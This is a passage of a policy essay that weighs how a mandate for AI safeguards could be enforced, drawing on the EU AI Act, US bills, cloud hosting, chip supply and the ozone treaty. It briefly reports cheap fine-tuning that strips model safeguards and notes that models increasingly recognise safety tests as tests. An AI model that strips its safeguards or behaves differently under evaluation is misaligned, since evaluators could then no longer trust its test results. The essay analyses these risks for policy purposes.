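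The fines could deter a large company even if the chance of detection were small. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. If Alphabet stood to gain €100 million by skipping safeguards, a 1.1 per cent chance of the full fine would cancel the gain (100 / 9,100 by the deterrence formula). For a small developer that stood to gain €1 million and faced the €15 million maximum, the chance would have to be about 6 per cent.

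The Commission might not impose such fines. It calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice", and Christoph notes that its early cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, produced no fines in their first year. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

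One part of the Act comes closer to requiring safeguards. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the ban covers general-purpose developers that fail to put reasonable safeguards in place. This rule should be easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe, because an inspector can request a prohibited type of image and check whether the system produces it.

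### American laws and bills

The US has no comparable federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. Both let companies write their own frameworks, so they hold each company to its own promises rather than to a common standard.

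California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a company stood to gain $100 million from a violation but would lose that gain if fined, these sums alone would deter it only if its chance of being fined exceeded 99 per cent. Bad publicity and lawsuits would probably worry it more than the fine.

Bills in Congress would raise the penalties. Mills reports that Senators Schatz and Warner proposed a permanent AI safety board in September 2026, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million a year for one continuing violation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another bill, which would bar developers of the largest models from deploying them, or releasing them as open source, unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. The minimum penalty would be $1 million a day.

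The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), goes much further. It would ban any AI that reaches a certain level of ability, so buyers would have no safe version to switch to. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set up rules and a review process. The penalties include 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

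Heavy penalties do little if nobody can tell who has broken the law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence to include any system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. An inspector would therefore have to judge both what a system does now and what other people could turn it into. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. If so, hundreds of millions of people would be using a banned product on the first day, and the installed stock would be a much larger problem than it was with car air conditioners.

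These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The bills may find more support in the next Congress, since the Democrats have won both chambers, but President Trump could still veto any that passed.

### A gap for stripped models

Under the EU's rules, someone who strips a model of its safeguards escapes almost all of its developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

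Stripping a model comes nowhere near that line. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³.

Someone who retrains the model on a million tokens of harmful answers uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ floating-point operations. The presumption would apply only if they used five million times as much compute, and even then they would only have to document their own changes.

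The Commission chose a high threshold to spare ordinary businesses that adapt models to their own work. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the one-third figure as a presumption and notes that a "significant change" in a model's systemic risk could count too, which leaves slightly more room for enforcement. The guidelines are not binding, so a court might accept that argument for a powerful model. It would be clearer to base the duty on what a change does to the safeguards, however little computing it takes.

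### Hosts and cloud companies

The sites that distribute stripped models are few enough to supervise. But the AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, which seems to exclude a site that only hosts other people's files. The Digital Services Act does cover online platforms and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. In January 2026 the Commission used it to investigate X after manipulated sexual images appeared there. The case involved Grok, the platform's AI tool.

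To use that law against stripped models in general, the EU would first have to make them illegal. Hosts could then remove most of the popular copies, which would work better against casual users than against determined ones.

Cloud companies are also easy to find. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research showing that only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the graphics chips that AI needs. A law could require these companies to ask their large customers what they run. But customers could lie, and checking their answers would mean inspecting private data or relying on attestation, which is still imperfect.

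### Professional users

The EU alone has tens of thousands of hospitals, banks and public bodies, but they have known addresses, auditors and licences they could lose. A public buyer could enforce the standard without a new law by requiring it in contracts and refusing to pay for anything else.

European enforcement against this group has barely begun. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. From December 2027, some organisations will have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights before using it, and send the results to a national authority. Those results would give inspectors a list of systems to check. But Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point.

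An organisation may comply while its staff do not. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, which found that 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employer had prohibited.

The survey measured how many organisations had at least one offender, a figure that can be high even when few employees break the rules. By the single-event formula, if each employee in an organisation of 1,000 had only a 0.12 per cent chance of using a prohibited tool, the chance of at least one offender would be about 70 per cent. The true share of employees could be much higher, since the survey did not measure it. Many of the tools were probably ordinary chatbots that employers had banned to protect confidential data. A certified model that staff were allowed to use would remove much of the temptation to use them.

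### Individuals

At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most use hosted services, so a mandate on providers would cover them without anyone inspecting their computers. The rest run models on their own computers, and police would rarely find those models.

The table combines this with evidence from earlier sections. Nobody has tried such a mandate, so the last column is a rough judgement.

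| Who has the duty | Number of targets | Means of detection | Penalty | Likely leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Dozens with large models | Notifications, tests, whistleblowers, chip records | Up to 3% of turnover in the EU, or withdrawal | A few per cent of large-scale computing, judging by chip smuggling, but more from developers abroad |
| Hosts and cloud companies | A few large ones, many small | Searches of model sites, customer checks | Up to 6% of turnover for platforms, if the models were illegal | Low for casual users, high for people who know where to look |
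| Professional users | Tens of thousands in the EU | Audits, contracts, attestation | Fines, lost licences and lost contracts | Low for official systems, unknown for staff |
| Individuals | Hundreds of millions | Almost none on private computers | Fines or prison, rarely imposed | Close to total among those who want unsafe AI |

Total leakage could still be small. If hosted services made up 95 per cent of AI use and had 1 per cent leakage, and private computers made up the other 5 per cent and had 40 per cent leakage, the total would be

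0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = about 3%.

An AI mandate with 97 per cent compliance would match the record on CFCs, where smuggling in the mid-1990s equalled 2.5 to 5 per cent of production before the phase-out. That would be a great success in limiting spam or bad medical advice. But the remaining 3 per cent would include most of the people who wanted AI for a serious crime, so the mandate could do little to prevent a disaster that one of them could cause alone.

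### Tools from the ozone treaty

The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) credits much of the ozone treaty's success to money for countries that joined and trade limits on those that stayed out.

Subsidies would suit an AI mandate well. Donors had paid $5 billion into the treaty's Multilateral Fund by November 2023, much of it to help developing countries switch to substitutes. At the $1 million per certification assumed earlier, certifying 50 cheap open-weight models a year would cost $50 million, and any number of firms could then use them. This would narrow the price gap, though only honest buyers would respond to that.

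Paying to stop production is harder to copy for AI. The fund paid China to close its CFC factories. The closest equivalent is paying a developer to host its best model without publishing the weights. The second-best open model would then become the best available, and its developer would want money too. Many people could also threaten to publish a modified model just to be paid not to, whereas few could have built a CFC factory just to collect compensation for closing it. Payment might therefore work only for a few expensive models, and only temporarily.

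Trade limits have more promise because so few companies can make advanced chips. The Stimson Center cites a count of about 15 companies making ozone-depleting gases when governments first grew concerned, and the chip supply is even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require, three make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Under the agreement they describe, members would normally refuse to send chips or chipmaking equipment to nonmembers.

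A version of this idea has reached the U.S. Senate in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until a law on AI safety passed. According to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, it would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect people from the dangers of AI. The export limit would make it harder for outsiders to train new models, but it would not affect model files they had already published, which cross borders without passing through customs.

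Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for large training runs, with

permits needed = computing used × risk multiplier.

Independent evaluators would set the multiplier. If permits for 10²⁶ calculations cost $100 million, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would pay $50 million for a run of that size, and one with a multiplier of 2 would pay $200 million. This would give developers a financial reason to improve their safeguards, which a simple limit on computing would not.

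The EU's HFC quotas already work like this. They multiply the quantity of each gas by its warming effect, which made the most harmful gases the most profitable to smuggle. Under Christoph's scheme, the developer with the weakest safeguards would likewise gain most from hiding a training run or splitting it into pieces too small to count. The multiplier would also depend on tests that models increasingly recognise as tests. Christoph acknowledges the risk of splitting, and adds that the amount of computing used is not the same as the harm done and that monitoring it could turn into surveillance of private research.

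### Is ozone a fair comparison?

Several writers doubt that a treaty on gases holds many lessons for AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dlal argues that people are wrong to see the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful precedent, because ozone depletion was an exceptionally easy problem, with few factories and simple substitutes. A commenter points out that AI is concentrated too, with a handful of leading laboratories in one country. The commenter is right about the most advanced models, but Dlal's objection holds for older ones, because thousands of people already publish versions with the safeguards removed.

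*Ozone and climate governance* (2018) questions whether the ozone treaty is a good model even for climate policy. It disputes the common beliefs that science drives policy and that policymakers need a single, unified scientific assessment. If it is right, the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, is unlikely to lead to a treaty simply by establishing the facts.

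Giving countries different deadlines could also cause more trouble than it did with CFCs. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not require China to cut its emissions, which provoked a backlash in the US. A ten-year delay for developing countries was acceptable for refrigerators, but the US would hardly give China ten extra years to develop AI without safeguards. A rule that exempted China would also not cover the country that produces the best open-weight models.

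An AI treaty could begin with the countries that control the chip supply and add others later. The Montreal Protocol grew this way, with 24 countries and the European Economic Community signing in September 1987 and the others joining over the next two decades. Your Undivided Attention's *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a podcast episode that draws lessons for AI from the ozone scientist Susan Solomon, says incorrectly that all 198 countries signed in Montreal.

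*Governing the Unprecedented* surveys work that compares AI with climate change, and criticises some of it for drifting into how much electricity AI uses. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU is pursuing a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hopes the midterm results will make the US more willing.

### The dispute over open weights

Any mandate on developers has to settle whether they may publish the weights of their most capable models. The main argument for restricting publication is that nobody can undo it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer who publishes the weights gives up all the controls it would have over a hosted model. Testing the original model for safety also reveals little about versions that others have altered, since researchers removed the safeguards from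 a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

Toh and Jain would restrict only the most capable models. Anyone could download small ones for learning, and researchers and businesses could register to use stronger ones. This fits the single-event calculation, because it restricts the models most likely to have a high q.

Gomes replies that closed models are vulnerable too. Researchers weakened the safeguards of an OpenAI model through the company's own retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Toh and Jain make the stronger argument, noting that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke access.

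Gomes argues more convincingly that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, people may turn to foreign providers and informal channels that nobody can audit. Poorer countries would suffer most. The US has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent, so many other countries can get advanced AI only by downloading it or by sending their data abroad. Gomes would keep weights open and put the controls in the chips that run them.

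The evidence for this displacement comes mainly from chip smuggling and from employees who use prohibited tools. It shows that some people evade restrictions, but not that evasion outweighs the use that restrictions prevent, and with CFCs it clearly did not. Controls built into chips would also take years to reach most computers, and would not affect the machines people already own.

A ban on publishing model weights in only one country would achieve little. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so it would have been just as good if the US had banned publication. American companies and researchers would have had fewer domestic models to choose from, and some might have switched to the Chinese one.

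In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) take a middle position. They would let developers publish a model when credible evidence shows that they can manage its risks, and would have governments prepare society for misuse. They warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not prove that open models are safe. But requiring evidence that the risks are manageable could amount to a ban on the strongest models, because no known safeguard survives determined retraining. Bengio and colleagues point out that policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof can leave people exposed. With open weights, waiting too long is the harder mistake to correct, because a government can later lift a restriction but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

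Others would put defence before prohibition. If unsafe models will circulate regardless of the law, governments could focus on fixing software, verifying payments and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Defence also works against people a mandate cannot reach, including those who trick a certified model or use a foreign one. In the single-event formula, a mandate reduces n and defence reduces q. With 1,000 users and a q of 0.01, the chance of a disaster is nearly 100 per cent. Cutting either n or q tenfold lowers it to 63 per cent, and cutting both tenfold lowers it to 9.5 per cent.

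Strengthening defences is therefore generally compatible with restricting weights, although the two can conflict. Restrictions would have hindered Hugging Face's staff, for example, when they needed an open model to analyse an attack. But restrictions can also help defenders by giving them time. In hacking, a company with early access to a closed model has several months to find and repair its own flaws before open models catch up. The same delay would help much less against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer, so the case for withholding weights is stronger for models that could help someone make a pathogen.
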